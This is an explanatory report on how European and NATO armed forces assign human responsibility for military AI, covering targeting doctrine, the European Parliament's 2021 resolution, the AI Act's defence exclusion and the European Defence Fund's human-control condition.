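# Human responsibility and the military chain of command for AI in European defence

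## How armed forces assign responsibility, and what AI changes

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, recognise objects, recommend targets or steer weapons. European Union institutions have issued a series of mostly non-binding policy texts on it. These texts commonly require that a person or an organisation always answer for the result when armed forces use AI. To ensure this, the drafters rely on the chain of command, the line of authority along which orders pass down from political leaders to the soldier who acts, and reports pass back up.

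European governments use military AI to different extents, and their approach now differs from that of the United States. According to ICDS (2026), a research institute in Tallinn, the United States puts speed of adoption first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans concentrate on adopting AI in a safe, transparent and accountable way. Whether they can do so depends on how armed forces assigned responsibility before they began using AI.

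### Who can answer, and for what

Responsibility and accountability differ in practice, although officials often treat the terms as synonyms. A person is responsible for an act when others attribute the act or its result to that person, and accountable when he or she has to explain the act to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. An officer may be responsible for a bombing but never become accountable for it, because nobody investigates.

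Lawyers also distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from legal persons, which are organisations that can hold rights and duties, such as companies, agencies and states. A legal person can pay compensation or lose a contract, but it cannot go to prison, and the International Criminal Court tries only natural persons. EU texts differ on which kind of person must answer for military AI, so "responsibility" may mean different things in different texts.

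Answerability takes several forms. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, regardless of the law. Disciplinary responsibility is owed to the service, whose authorities can reprimand, demote or dismiss a soldier who disobeys orders or neglects a duty. A court establishes criminal responsibility by convicting someone, and it can convict a superior who failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its armed forces' wrongful acts, usually by stopping them and making reparation. It can arise even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

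### Delegation

No commander can take every decision, so commanders delegate authority to subordinates. *AR 600–20* (2025), the U.S. Army's regulation on command policy, states plainly that commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They may hold subordinates responsible for how they use delegated authority, but they keep overall responsibility for the command's actions.

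NATO, a military alliance that includes 23 of the EU's 27 member states, treats delegation as a strength. Under "mission command", a central tenet of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine*, the superior sets the intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out, so that the force can adapt faster than its opponent.

Under the American rule, a commander keeps a broad, organisational responsibility. A colonel whose unit fails badly may lose the post without having committed any offence. Criminal courts ask narrower questions about what a superior knew and could have prevented, so a commander who is responsible in the army's sense may well be innocent under criminal law.

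### One order to strike

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes in detail how an order to strike comes about. Suppose the eventual target is an enemy ammunition depot.

The sequence starts with a political body, the North Atlantic Council, in which every NATO government has a seat. The Council approves the rules of engagement, which state when troops may use force, and a list of "target sets", the broad categories of things they may attack. It does not normally review individual targets, such as a particular depot. NATO's top operational commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, turns these approvals into military direction for the commander of the joint task force that will fight. An annex to the operation plan records who holds "target engagement authority", the power to approve a strike, and how far down the chain of command the holder may delegate it.

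Intelligence staff then identify and locate the depot, describe its function and open an electronic folder on it. Staff at least one level above the task force coordinate a check on the quality of the intelligence. The depot goes on a list of candidate targets and comes before a Target Validation Board. The task force commander chairs the board or delegates that role to a staff branch. Operations, intelligence and legal staff help the board assess whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict), and whether the sources are credible.

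Once the board has validated the target, specialists choose a weapon and estimate the likely harm to civilians. The commander weighs that harm against the expected military advantage and approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to the force's air, land and naval components to engage. The component assigned the depot plans the mission, finds and tracks the target, obtains final approval and attacks. The crew has its own duty to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the building is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive, even though several senior people have already approved the attack.

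Commanders are responsible for targeting, and legal advisers advise them from the start but do not decide. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Legal AOC Integration*, guidance for lawyers in an air operations centre, the adviser on a fast-moving strike considers whether the target data are sufficient and accurate, whether the attack complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and whether safeguards exist against hitting friendly forces. The adviser also helps ensure that approval has come from someone with the authority to give it.

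That last check matters because different targets require approval from different levels of command. In NATO's sample table for urgent targets, a component commander may approve an attack on an anti-aircraft missile system. The task force commander must approve an attack on a loaded ballistic-missile launcher, and the Supreme Allied Commander must approve one on the enemy's political leadership. Commanders can also delegate authority to much lower levels. When aircraft support troops on the ground, the supported commander may let a forward controller clear the release of weapons in a specific engagement, but the supported commander remains responsible for that ordnance.

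If the depot turns out to be a school, more than one person may have to answer for the strike. NATO's doctrine places individual responsibility and accountability for complying with IHL "at all levels, including governmental level". The analysts, the board, the commander and the crew each made part of the decision and relied on other people's work. Staff must keep formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, which gives an investigator a starting point. But long before AI was added to the process, many people contributed to a strike, and it was already hard to apportion blame among them.

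### Why defence stays national in the EU

An EU-led operation also separates the commander who directs the troops from the state that can punish them. This separation comes from the EU treaties. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has a common security and defence policy but no army, and Article 42 provides for operations that use forces lent by the member states. Governments decide on this policy in the Council of the EU, usually unanimously. The treaty excludes legislative acts from this field and gives the EU's Court of Justice only limited jurisdiction over it. EU institutions therefore cannot simply pass a law on how a national army may use AI in combat, which largely explains why so many of their texts on this are recommendations.

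The *EU Concept for Military Command and Control* (2019), from the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), gives the Council overall responsibility for an EU military operation. The Council approves the operation plan and the rules of engagement, and chooses the operation commander. The Political and Security Committee, made up of national representatives, exercises political control. The operation commander works from a headquarters outside the theatre. The next level down is a force commander in the theatre, followed by the commanders of the land, air and naval components.

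For executive operations, as opposed to training and advisory missions, the Council has mostly had to assemble this chain case by case around a headquarters lent by a member state. In 2019 France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain each offered one. *Command and Control for the CSDP* (Lawrence, 2022) traces the call for an EU operation headquarters at this level to a paper that EU defence ministers discussed in February 2000. The EU's own standing headquarters, the Military Planning and Conduct Capability, began with non-executive missions. Its planners then aimed for it to run one executive operation the size of an EU battlegroup, and by February 2025 EEAS (2025) listed two small executive operations or one medium-scale operation.

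Member states place troops under this chain by a "transfer of authority". This gives the operation commander at most "operational control", the power to direct assigned forces in specific tasks, usually within limits of function, time or place. "Full command", which covers every aspect of operations and administration, exists only within national services. States may also attach caveats that bar their troops from certain tasks. Similarly, a national representative in NATO can veto his or her country's part in a particular strike. The U.S. Army also lets foreign officers exercise operational control over American units, with authorisation, but never command.

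Discipline stays with the state as well. An Italian admiral in charge of an EU naval operation can send a Greek frigate to a patrol area, but it is up to the Greek authorities to punish a member of its crew under Greek law. The EU's agreements with host countries usually leave criminal and disciplinary jurisdiction to the state that sent the troops. The operation commander may report civilian casualties and suspected crimes against IHL to Brussels, but prosecution then depends on a national authority. If an AI system contributed to the harm, the officer who directed its use may serve one state and the operator another, while the EU body that approved the plan cannot try either of them.

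### Where AI enters the sequence

Two kinds of system matter most for responsibility, and they act on different parts of the strike sequence.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, formally leaving the decision to a human. Analysts use it early in the process, when they search for targets, identify them and compile target folders. It can also rank candidate targets or suggest weapons. Every approval in the sequence can remain in place while people do less of the work behind it. An analyst who once built the case for a target now checks a case built by software. If the software produces candidates faster than staff can examine them, the board and the lawyer have to delay some of them or spend less time on each one.

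Commanders relied on calculations before AI, including NATO's method for estimating civilian harm. That method is meant "to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander", who must still judge proportionality. The same rule would fit an AI recommendation, but it assumes that the commander is in a position to judge. Even with the older method, this is not always the case, because NATO uses the American procedure and the weapons data it needs may be unavailable to some member states. AI bought abroad extends this dependence on other countries. According to ICDS, Europeans assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would continue to comply with principles the allies had agreed on, but the change in American policy has weakened that assumption.

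An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It takes over the last steps of an attack, which are fixing the target's position, tracking it, confirming what it is and engaging it. The human decision comes earlier and is more general. A commander approves a type of target, an area and a period of time, without knowing which specific target the weapon will hit.

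Armed forces already approve targets by category. NATO's table for urgent targets lists types of target in advance, with the desired effect and the permitted level of civilian harm for each. But a commander must still obtain positive identification of the actual target and authorise the attack, and the crew can still call it off. An autonomous weapon removes those last human checks, so there is no one to notice, for example, that there are children in the yard.

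### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats describe the role left to people by its position relative to the machine's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system can carry it out. With a human *on* the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Some naval guns defend ships against missiles this way, because a missile may leave too little time to approve each attack. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, or at all, once the system is active.

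These labels describe a person's place in the decision process but give little information about what that person can do. An operator is in the loop whether they have seconds to approve each target on a screen that shows only the machine's conclusion, or an hour, the raw imagery and a lawyer. The operator with only seconds is far more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A supervisor on the loop with a good view and a working stop button may have more influence than that operator.

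Many governments and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" to mean that people understand a system well enough, and have enough power to intervene, for its use of force to count as a human decision. They disagree about how much understanding and power this requires. *JSP 936 Part 1*, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, ties human responsibility and accountability to such control, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". That wording lets the human role vary with the system and the setting, which is sensible for a ministry that buys everything from logistics software to missiles, but someone still has to judge how much involvement is enough in each case.

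### Naming a person

Britain is outside the EU, but its practice shows how a government can act on the demand for a responsible human. Its defence principles, as officially summarised in RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), require that human responsibility for AI-enabled systems be clearly established, with defined means of human control throughout their lifecycles. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* adds that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". Each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

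Naming a responsible person on an organisation chart establishes whom to ask when harm occurs, but it does not give that person the time, information or authority to prevent it. *The UK's AI Principles*, from a set of teaching cards on military ethics, contains a stricter condition: the designated duty holder should not accept responsibility for a system without being satisfied that he or she can exercise control commensurate with the risks. If applied strictly, this condition would oblige some officers to refuse the role.

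A companion card, *Case Studies*, describes a scenario in which refusal comes too late. A commander launches an urgent strike on an AI system's recommendation. The data on civilian movements are flawed, many civilians die, and the strike fails to achieve its military purpose. The card asks whether responsibility lies with the commander who approved the recommendation or with the developers whose system miscalculated. Under the U.S. Army's rule, the commander is responsible, because commanders answer for everything their command does. Some philosophers reply that it may be unfair to blame people for errors they could not have detected, and that there may then be nobody left to blame. The wartime cases test whether naming a person in the chain of command makes that person truly answerable or only nominally so.

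## The European Parliament's 2021 resolution on military AI

On 20 January 2021 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on how international law applies to civil and military uses of AI. The vote was 364 to 274, with 52 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial intelligence*. Half of the text, paragraphs 3 to 50, covers military AI, including Parliament's position on who is responsible when such a system does harm.

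Gilles Lebreton, of France's nationalist Rassemblement National, drafted the text for the Legal Affairs Committee. In the explanatory statement to the committee's version, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), he applies the general principles to every military use of AI: logistics, intelligence processing, real-time decision support, defensive systems and weapons. The plenary kept the numbering and substance of the committee's provisions on responsibility in the adopted resolution, which appeared in Bulgarian as the European Parliament's *Изкуствен интелект* (2021).

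### A human being who can be identified

The resolution's central demand is in paragraph 8, which says that autonomous decision-making should not absolve humans of responsibility and that people must always bear ultimate responsibility for decisions, "so that the human responsible for the decision can be identified". Only a natural person can meet this requirement. If the ammunition depot in the earlier example turned out to be a school, an inquiry would have to name the person responsible, not just the defence ministry.

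It is less clear who should be named as "the human responsible" under paragraph 8. The wording fits a decision made by one person, but in a NATO strike several people share the decision. An inquiry could identify them all and still be unable to tell from the paragraph which of them was "the human responsible".

Lebreton's draft of July 2020 was more practical because it required a decision-making process that was "traceable, so that the decision-maker can be identified and held responsible where necessary", as quoted in *European Parliament’s New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*. In the adopted paragraph, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) instead declare that humans are ultimately responsible and expect that the responsible person can then be identified. That may not follow, because an army can accept that some human was responsible for a strike and still have no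 log of who accepted the software's recommendation. Parliament did keep traceability among the general principles in other paragraphs, but did not specify what armed forces should record.

The idea of "ultimate responsibility" may have come from outside defence. Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's documents, lists an amendment with very similar language in *Activities of David CORMAND related to 2020/2013(INI)*. Cormand, a French Green MEP, proposed it for another committee's draft opinion. Under the amendment, humans "must always bear ultimate responsibility" for decisions that might harm individuals or society. It cites as its basis Directive 2018/958, which covers how governments assess new rules for regulated professions. If paragraph 8 came from this amendment, its model was someone like a doctor, who makes a decision and signs for it, whereas soldiers act on orders, using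 information that other people have prepared.

### States, parties to a conflict and individuals

Under paragraph 9, member states, parties to a conflict and individuals must obey international law when they use military AI. They are responsible for what the systems do, including accidental or unwanted effects, and cannot avoid that responsibility by arguing that the software behaved unexpectedly.

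This list mixes different kinds of bearer. A member state is a legal person and an individual is a natural person, while a party to a conflict may be a state or an armed group with no legal personality.

The Foreign Affairs Committee, which advised on the military part, had emphasised human responsibility more than the adopted text does. Its opinion of July 2020, which the European Parliament printed with the report, also listed states, parties and individuals, but added that the human being remains responsible for the intended, unintended or undesirable effects of AI on the battlefield. The adopted paragraph assigns responsibility for such effects to the whole list and omits the sentence about the human being. It also narrows "states" to "member states", so it covers an ally outside the EU only if that ally is a party to the conflict.

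A more useful sentence in the same opinion held the civil or military authorities that had deployed a system responsible if the system went beyond its intended limits in a theatre of operations. This would have given investigators a starting point, but the sentence was left out of the final resolution.

Parliament did not specify how to divide responsibility among those it named. Suppose that during an EU operation a recognition system mistakes a bus for a military lorry. A Greek operator under an Italian commander confirms the target, and the strike kills the passengers. Under paragraph 9, the operator, the commander and their two states could all be held responsible. The paragraph does not specify whether each is fully responsible, who pays compensation, or whether punishing the operator releases anyone else from responsibility. It does not cover the EU itself, whose Council approved the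 operation plan, unless the EU counts as a party to the conflict.

The reference to accidental effects causes another difficulty. A state can answer for an accident by explaining it and compensating the victims, but responsibility is much harsher for an individual if it means blame. A soldier could be responsible under paragraph 9 for an effect that nobody could have foreseen, yet innocent under criminal law. MEPs probably wanted to rule out the excuse that the machine did it and to leave the degree of blame to existing law, but they did not write that down.

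Paragraph 8 requires a human being to be behind every decision, even when a state also answers for the result under paragraph 9. Summarising the two paragraphs as a demand that "a natural or legal person" always answer for military AI is slightly misleading, because "or" suggests that either kind of person will do. The phrase does not appear in the military part of the resolution.

### Judgement along the chain of command

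An identifiable human officer may still approve whatever the software proposes. MEPs address this danger in paragraph 22, where they point to the clear risks of basing a human decision exclusively on data, profiles and recommendations from machines. They call for transparency, explainability, human intervention and stress tests, and for an independent authority to audit high-risk AI periodically, including military AI.

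This paragraph of the resolution applies most directly to decision-support systems, but the word "exclusively" makes its requirement easy to meet. An analyst who glances at one satellite photograph before accepting a target no longer relies on the machine alone, although automation bias may lead to the same result. The audit would be a stronger safeguard, but it would require national governments to open classified systems to an outside body, which Parliament cannot compel them to do.

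Paragraph 25 sets out a long list of principles, including predictability, traceability and the distinction between combatants and non-combatants, and then insists that a human must always assess proportionality. It describes this as weighing the aim of a military action against the means used. IHL instead requires a commander to compare the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. A small bomb may be a modest means of killing one enemy soldier, but using it in a crowded market may still be unlawful because of the expected harm to civilians.

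Even with this loose definition, the rule would bar a commander from delegating the final weighing to a program. But software may supply the estimate of civilian harm, and if that estimate is wrong, a human can weigh it conscientiously and still reach the wrong answer.

In paragraph 26 Parliament comes closest to describing a working chain of command. The operator must fully understand the situation, notice changes in it and be able to intervene in an attack or stop it. The system must be predictable, reliable and resilient. MEPs considered these conditions necessary for applying IHL throughout the chain of command and control. They added that AI systems must allow the humans in charge to exercise meaningful control, take full responsibility and answer for every use.

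This requirement applies to the machine as well as to the person. A system so opaque or so fast that nobody can control it meaningfully fails paragraph 26, whichever officer the ministry has named as responsible. The paragraph is also very demanding, since even an experienced pilot in the depot strike lacks full understanding of the situation and has to trust the analysts who said what the building was. Parliament did not say how much the operator may rely on others for this understanding, or who decides that a system fails the requirement.

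The Foreign Affairs Committee's earlier draft placed responsibility higher up, requiring AI systems to let "the military leadership" assume its full responsibility, according to Parltrack's *11 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2013(INI)*, which lists changes the Spanish MEP proposed in June 2020. Parliament replaced the leadership with the humans in charge, which included junior officers and operators but made it less clear who is responsible. A chief of staff can hardly deny belonging to the military leadership, but several officers in a busy targeting cell may each believe that a colleague is in charge of the software.

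The committee had used the phrase "military leadership" a few weeks earlier, while advising on Parliament's October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI. The Spanish Socialist Iban García del Blanco steered that resolution through Parliament, and CAIDP's *European Parliament Adopts Resolutions on AI* describes it as a call for legal obligations on AI and robotics. The committee's draft opinion for it placed "the entire responsibility" for designing, deploying and using military AI on human operators, yet also had the leadership assume "its full responsibility" for lethal action. Operators and leaders cannot both hold all of the same responsibility. Perhaps the drafters meant that operators answer for running the system and leaders for ordering its use, which would be a sensible division, but the draft does not say so.

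Nart also wanted a different kind of control from the draft, which applied the human-in-the-loop principle to command and control. His amendment in Parltrack's *19 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2012(INL)* refers to a human *on* the loop at leadership level, which would let leaders supervise a system without approving each of its actions. The 2021 resolution left this disagreement unresolved, most visibly in its passages on autonomous weapons.

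### Lethal autonomous weapons, banned and permitted

Parliament had opposed autonomous weapons for years. In a 2014 resolution on armed drones, it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons that could carry out strikes "without human intervention", according to *European Parliament’s New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI*. On 12 September 2018, it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that could strike without "meaningful human control". This was a stricter test, because a person who presses a button without understanding the target has intervened but hardly controls the attack.

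In the 2018 resolution, MEPs also urged EU governments to adopt a common position ensuring such control over the critical functions of weapons, "including during deployment", according to *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018). They repeated this request in paragraph 35 of the 2021 resolution.

Paragraph 27 repeats the 2018 definition of LAWS as weapon systems that lack meaningful human control over the selection and attack of individual targets. In paragraph 29, Parliament insists on a ban on "killer robots". Yet in paragraph 34 it accepts LAWS as a last resort, and as lawful, provided they are under strict human control and a human can take over command at any time. In paragraph 37 it also wants states to set out in advance when they may use LAWS, in texts open to the public or at least to the national parliament. Under the definition in paragraph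 27, however, a weapon under strict human control is not a LAWS, so no LAWS could meet the conditions in paragraph 34.

The contradiction probably arose because the drafters used "LAWS" in two senses. Lebreton's draft already treated LAWS as lawful if control was strict enough for a human to take command. The term there seems to mean any lethal weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, and whether its use is legal depends on the amount of control. In the 2018 usage, a weapon is a LAWS because it lacks human control, and the law should ban all LAWS. Replacing "LAWS" in paragraph 34 with "weapons with autonomous functions" removes most of the contradiction.

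Disagreement remains about how much human control is enough. For example, a drone might search an area for tanks and attack those it finds, while a supervisor watches and can call it off. This may well pass the test in paragraph 34, because a human can take over, but it fails under paragraph 27, which also requires human operators to take every decision to select a target and use lethal force. The difference affects who is accountable, and for what. A person who chose the tank is accountable for that choice, while a supervisor is accountable for failing to stop the drone, and that failure is harder to establish if the supervisor had only a few seconds to act.

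None of the language versions sets a threshold for control, and differences in translation add to the uncertainty. The English summary uses "meaningful" control, while the French text uses "véritable" (genuine) control. In paragraph 27, the Bulgarian translators used one adjective for the control that LAWS lack and another for the control that operators must exercise.

Other passages also show signs of having had several drafters. In its final opinion, the Foreign Affairs Committee held that no authority may certify a military AI system that breaches humanitarian principles. Paragraph 7 of the resolution omits the words about breaching them, so read literally it forbids the certification of any military AI, while paragraph 14 calls for rigorous certification. Paragraph 30 requires AI in a military context to be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and recognise surrender. This makes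 sense for a weapon, but a program that schedules lorry repairs cannot do it and has no need to, although Lebreton meant the general principles to cover logistics too. A defence ministry that wanted to follow the resolution would first have to decide which sentences apply to which systems.

### The vote and its effect

The European Parliament's procedure file, *Artificial intelligence*, classes the 2021 text as an own-initiative resolution, which states Parliament's views and creates no legal duties for ministries. An army that cannot identify the human responsible for a strike may break its own rules or international law, but no court could enforce this resolution against it. Parliament's President forwarded the text to the Council and the Commission, and the Commission responded on 9 July 2021.

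The October 2020 ethics resolution took a somewhat stronger form, the legislative initiative, in which Parliament asks the Commission to propose a law. The Commission must give reasons if it refuses. Even a legislative initiative cannot lead to an EU law on combat operations, which are outside the EU's legislative powers. MEPs can still use a resolution as their position in negotiations where they have a vote, such as those on EU spending. National parliaments and campaigners can also cite it against governments that claim to share its principles.

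The 2021 vote was a weaker political signal than the 2018 vote. According to Conn, 82% of voting members supported the 2018 resolution; in 2021, 53% voted in favour. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial intelligence* breaks down the 2021 result by political group. The centre-right European People's Party cast 176 votes in favour and one against. Most members of the two groups further to the right, the European Conservatives and Reformists and Identity and Democracy, also voted in favour. Opponents included 132 of the 142 Socialists and Democrats who voted, 71 of 72 Greens and all 38 members of The Left. The liberal group, Renew Europe, split, with 53 in favour, 25 against and 18 abstentions.

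The roll call does not record reasons, but some opponents probably objected to the resolution's content. Members who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons had reason to dislike a text that called such weapons lawful under certain conditions. Some on the left wanted a much broader ban. Mick Wallace, an Irish MEP in The Left, had proposed that the Foreign Affairs Committee call for a complete ban on AI in military affairs, as Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2013(INI)* shows. Five days before the vote, MEPs from the same group released a study they had commissioned on the threats from AI in EU defence programmes, according to Agence Europe's *Report by The Left on impact and threats of artificial intelligence* (2021).

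The rapporteur's party may have mattered as much. Lebreton sat with Identity and Democracy and greeted the result as the adoption of "the RN report", a headline reproduced in *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*. Socialist and Green members have often refused to support far-right reports whatever their content. The Legal Affairs Committee had approved the draft by 16 votes to 4 in December 2020, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The plenary then left the provisions on responsibility unchanged, and few MEPs of any group would object to naming a responsible human, so those provisions are unlikely to have divided the chamber.

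Parliament backed AI policy in general by a much larger majority. On 3 May 2022 it adopted a resolution on AI in the digital age by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions (European Parliament, 2022). In that resolution, MEPs worried that the EU had fallen behind the United States and China, and they wanted the EU to set global standards. Human control returned to the agenda at a committee workshop in July 2026. Members receive information at workshops but do not vote, so this one could not correct the drafting of the 2021 resolution.

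Parliament has had more effect where it shares the power to legislate. In paragraph 41 of the 2021 resolution, it welcomed an agreement with the Council to deny European Defence Fund money to lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over target selection and engagement.

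## What binding EU law covers: the AI Act and the European Defence Fund

The agreement on funding became Article 10(6) of the regulation on the European Defence Fund, an EU programme that pays companies and research institutes from several countries to develop military technology together. Few other binding EU rules deal with military AI, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not cover armed forces.

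### The military exclusion in the AI Act

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to risk. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that police and border guards use on people. Some duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and others on the "deployer", which uses it.

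Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems in so far as providers market them, or deployers use them, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies equally to armies and to private contractors doing this work.

The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so software that is exempt when soldiers use it to look for tanks can be covered by the Act when the police use it to look for a suspect.

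Legislators gave two reasons in *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The first is that member states have sole responsibility for national security under the EU treaties. The second is that public international law already governs defence policy, and legislators considered it the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

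The recital also deals with mixed uses. A company that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply with the Act. If an army buys a civilian system and uses it for defence, that use is outside the Act. Anyone who uses a purely military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, must ensure that it complies.

If an army lends its drone-surveillance software to the police for a political summit, and the police use it to identify people in the crowd, they may have to take on a provider's duties as well as a deployer's. They would then need technical documentation that the supplier may never have written or the army may have classified. A police force that followed the rules would probably have to use a different tool, though a less scrupulous government could try to avoid these duties by describing the whole summit as a national security matter.

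### One model, two customers

Suppose a company sells an image-recognition model to a national border agency and to an army. The agency uses it to detect people near a land border, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The army uses it to find targets in drone footage.

If the company offers one product to both civilian and military customers, it must build that product to the civilian standard. The software must record events automatically, and its design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The army's copy will have these features too, but the Act does not require the army to use them. If the company develops a separate version only for defence, it need not include them.

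| Duty under the AI Act | Border agency | Army with the shared product | Army with a military-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software logs events automatically | Required | Built in for the civilian market | No duty |
| User keeps the logs | At least six months | No duty | No duty |
| Design allows human oversight | Required | Built in for the civilian market | No duty |
| User assigns competent people to oversee the system | Required | No duty | No duty |
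| Supplier keeps technical documentation | Ten years | Exists for the civilian market | No duty |

The fourth duty matters most for responsibility. The border agency must assign oversight to natural persons who have the competence, training and authority to carry it out. This is close to what MEPs wanted for armed forces in 2021, and better in one respect, because it requires the overseer to have authority. If a border guard wrongly detains someone on the software's advice, an investigator can ask for the logs and the overseer's name, whereas an investigator looking into a mistaken air strike depends on whatever records national military rules require.

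The civilian rules are still less firm than the table suggests. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control. The Act also requires two people to verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition from a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for border control if legislators consider it disproportionate.

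### Whether the exclusion is justified

National governments have a strong legal case for the exclusion because of the limits set by the treaties. A product-safety law is also poorly suited to weapons, which are meant to cause harm. Governments have a further reason to want secrecy. Under the Act, supervisory authorities can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code. For a military system, this material could reveal weaknesses, such as which tanks the software fails to recognise.

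Secrecy is a weaker reason for excluding military AI than it seems, because the Act already allows for it elsewhere. Police and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database. Legislators could have set up a similar arrangement for armies, with security-cleared national inspectors.

The argument from international law is also incomplete. International humanitarian law restricts what a commander may attack and requires precautions, but it has no detailed rules on what software must log or how long a supplier must keep its test results. An investigator would need these records to find out who relied on what. The exclusion therefore makes most sense for decisions to use force and least for record-keeping. The Act does not prevent a defence ministry from writing the Act's civilian duties into its contracts, which can close much of this gap.

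Another objection is that the AI Act's national security exception contradicts earlier case law of the EU's Court of Justice. Vogiatzoglou argues this in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law. According to the article, a security measure that a state carries out entirely by itself can fall outside EU law, but the court can review measures that impose obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act, however, exempts private and public bodies alike. The article also points out that national security and public security overlap, both in their definitions and in the institutions that handle them. The court has read the national security exemption in EU data protection law narrowly, so some AI systems exempt from the AI Act may still have to comply with data protection rules.

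This objection is more persuasive for intelligence and border work than for combat. A court could well find that EU law applies to a company scanning travellers' faces for a security service, but it is much less likely to find that it applies to an air force choosing targets abroad.

The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, also excludes matters relating to national defence from its 2024 Framework Convention on AI, which the EU has signed. The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 statute already put national defence outside its remit. States need not apply the convention to national security either, but their activities in that area must still respect international law, including human rights.

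### The Defence Fund's condition

EU institutions have more power over military AI when they pay for it. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* provides about €9.5 billion for the Defence Fund between 2021 and 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development. Article 10(6) bars funding for products that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no "possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and attacking human targets.

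*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a note for the campaign group Article 36, describes the Fund's regulation as the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. The regulation binds the Commission and applicants for EU money, but it does not stop an army from using autonomous weapons.

The condition is also narrow, because it requires human control to be possible but doesn't require anyone to exercise it. A drone that a person can steer, but that can also find and attack targets on its own, might still qualify for funding. The condition covers only strikes "against humans", which clearly leaves out a weapon that attacks unmanned radars, while a weapon that attacks crewed tanks is harder to classify. None of the regulation's 24 definitions covers "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control", and its definition of "control" refers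 to decisive influence over a company.

The same paragraph still allows funding for early warning systems and countermeasures "for defensive purposes", most obviously missile defence. This exception matters mainly for systems that might also kill people, for instance by shooting at a crewed aircraft, because a gun that shoots only at missiles makes no strikes against humans and hardly needs it. A manufacturer could also present an automatic sentry gun as a defensive countermeasure, and no definition in the regulation would settle whether it is one.

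### How the Commission screens proposals

Applicants, normally a consortium of at least three organisations from three countries, first prepare an ethics self-assessment. The Commission screens it with the help of independent experts before signing a funding agreement. If the screening reveals serious ethical issues, the Commission can order a fuller assessment. It must then write any conditions for sensitive work into the agreement or, if it finds the proposal ethically unacceptable, reject it.

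ENAAT (2025), a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It also finds it suspicious that the Commission excluded no company from the 2021 call under the EU's Financial Regulation. The first criticism is stronger, because applicants know their system best but lose funding if they describe its autonomy too candidly. The lack of exclusions proves little about autonomous weapons, because the Financial Regulation mostly excludes companies for reasons such as insolvency, fraud and professional misconduct.

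The European Defence Fund's condition on human control applies only to weapons, so even perfect screening would miss most military AI. Software that recommends human targets is a decision-support system, not a weapon, and can receive money without meeting the condition. This is a large omission, because the Fund's regulation lists intelligence, surveillance and command systems among the fields the Fund should support. A consortium must still comply with international law and pass the ethics screening, but neither requirement specifies how long an officer should have to check the software's recommendation.

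The condition does not cover weapons that governments develop or buy with their own money, and it constrains funded products less once development ends. The EU does not own what it has paid to develop, and member states decide on exports. The Commission can reclaim its money after certain transfers of ownership outside the participating countries, but the articles on ownership contain no similar rule for an army that later installs an update removing human control.

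### From human control to a chain of command

The condition in Article 10(6) keeps its original wording in the version of the regulation in force since 23 December 2025, which admits Ukraine to the Fund and loosens some financial rules. In June 2026 negotiators from Parliament and the Council agreed on measures to speed up defence investment, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs strike a deal to strengthen Europe’s defence readiness* (2026). The wider package includes amendments to the Fund's regulation, so applicants should check the latest text.

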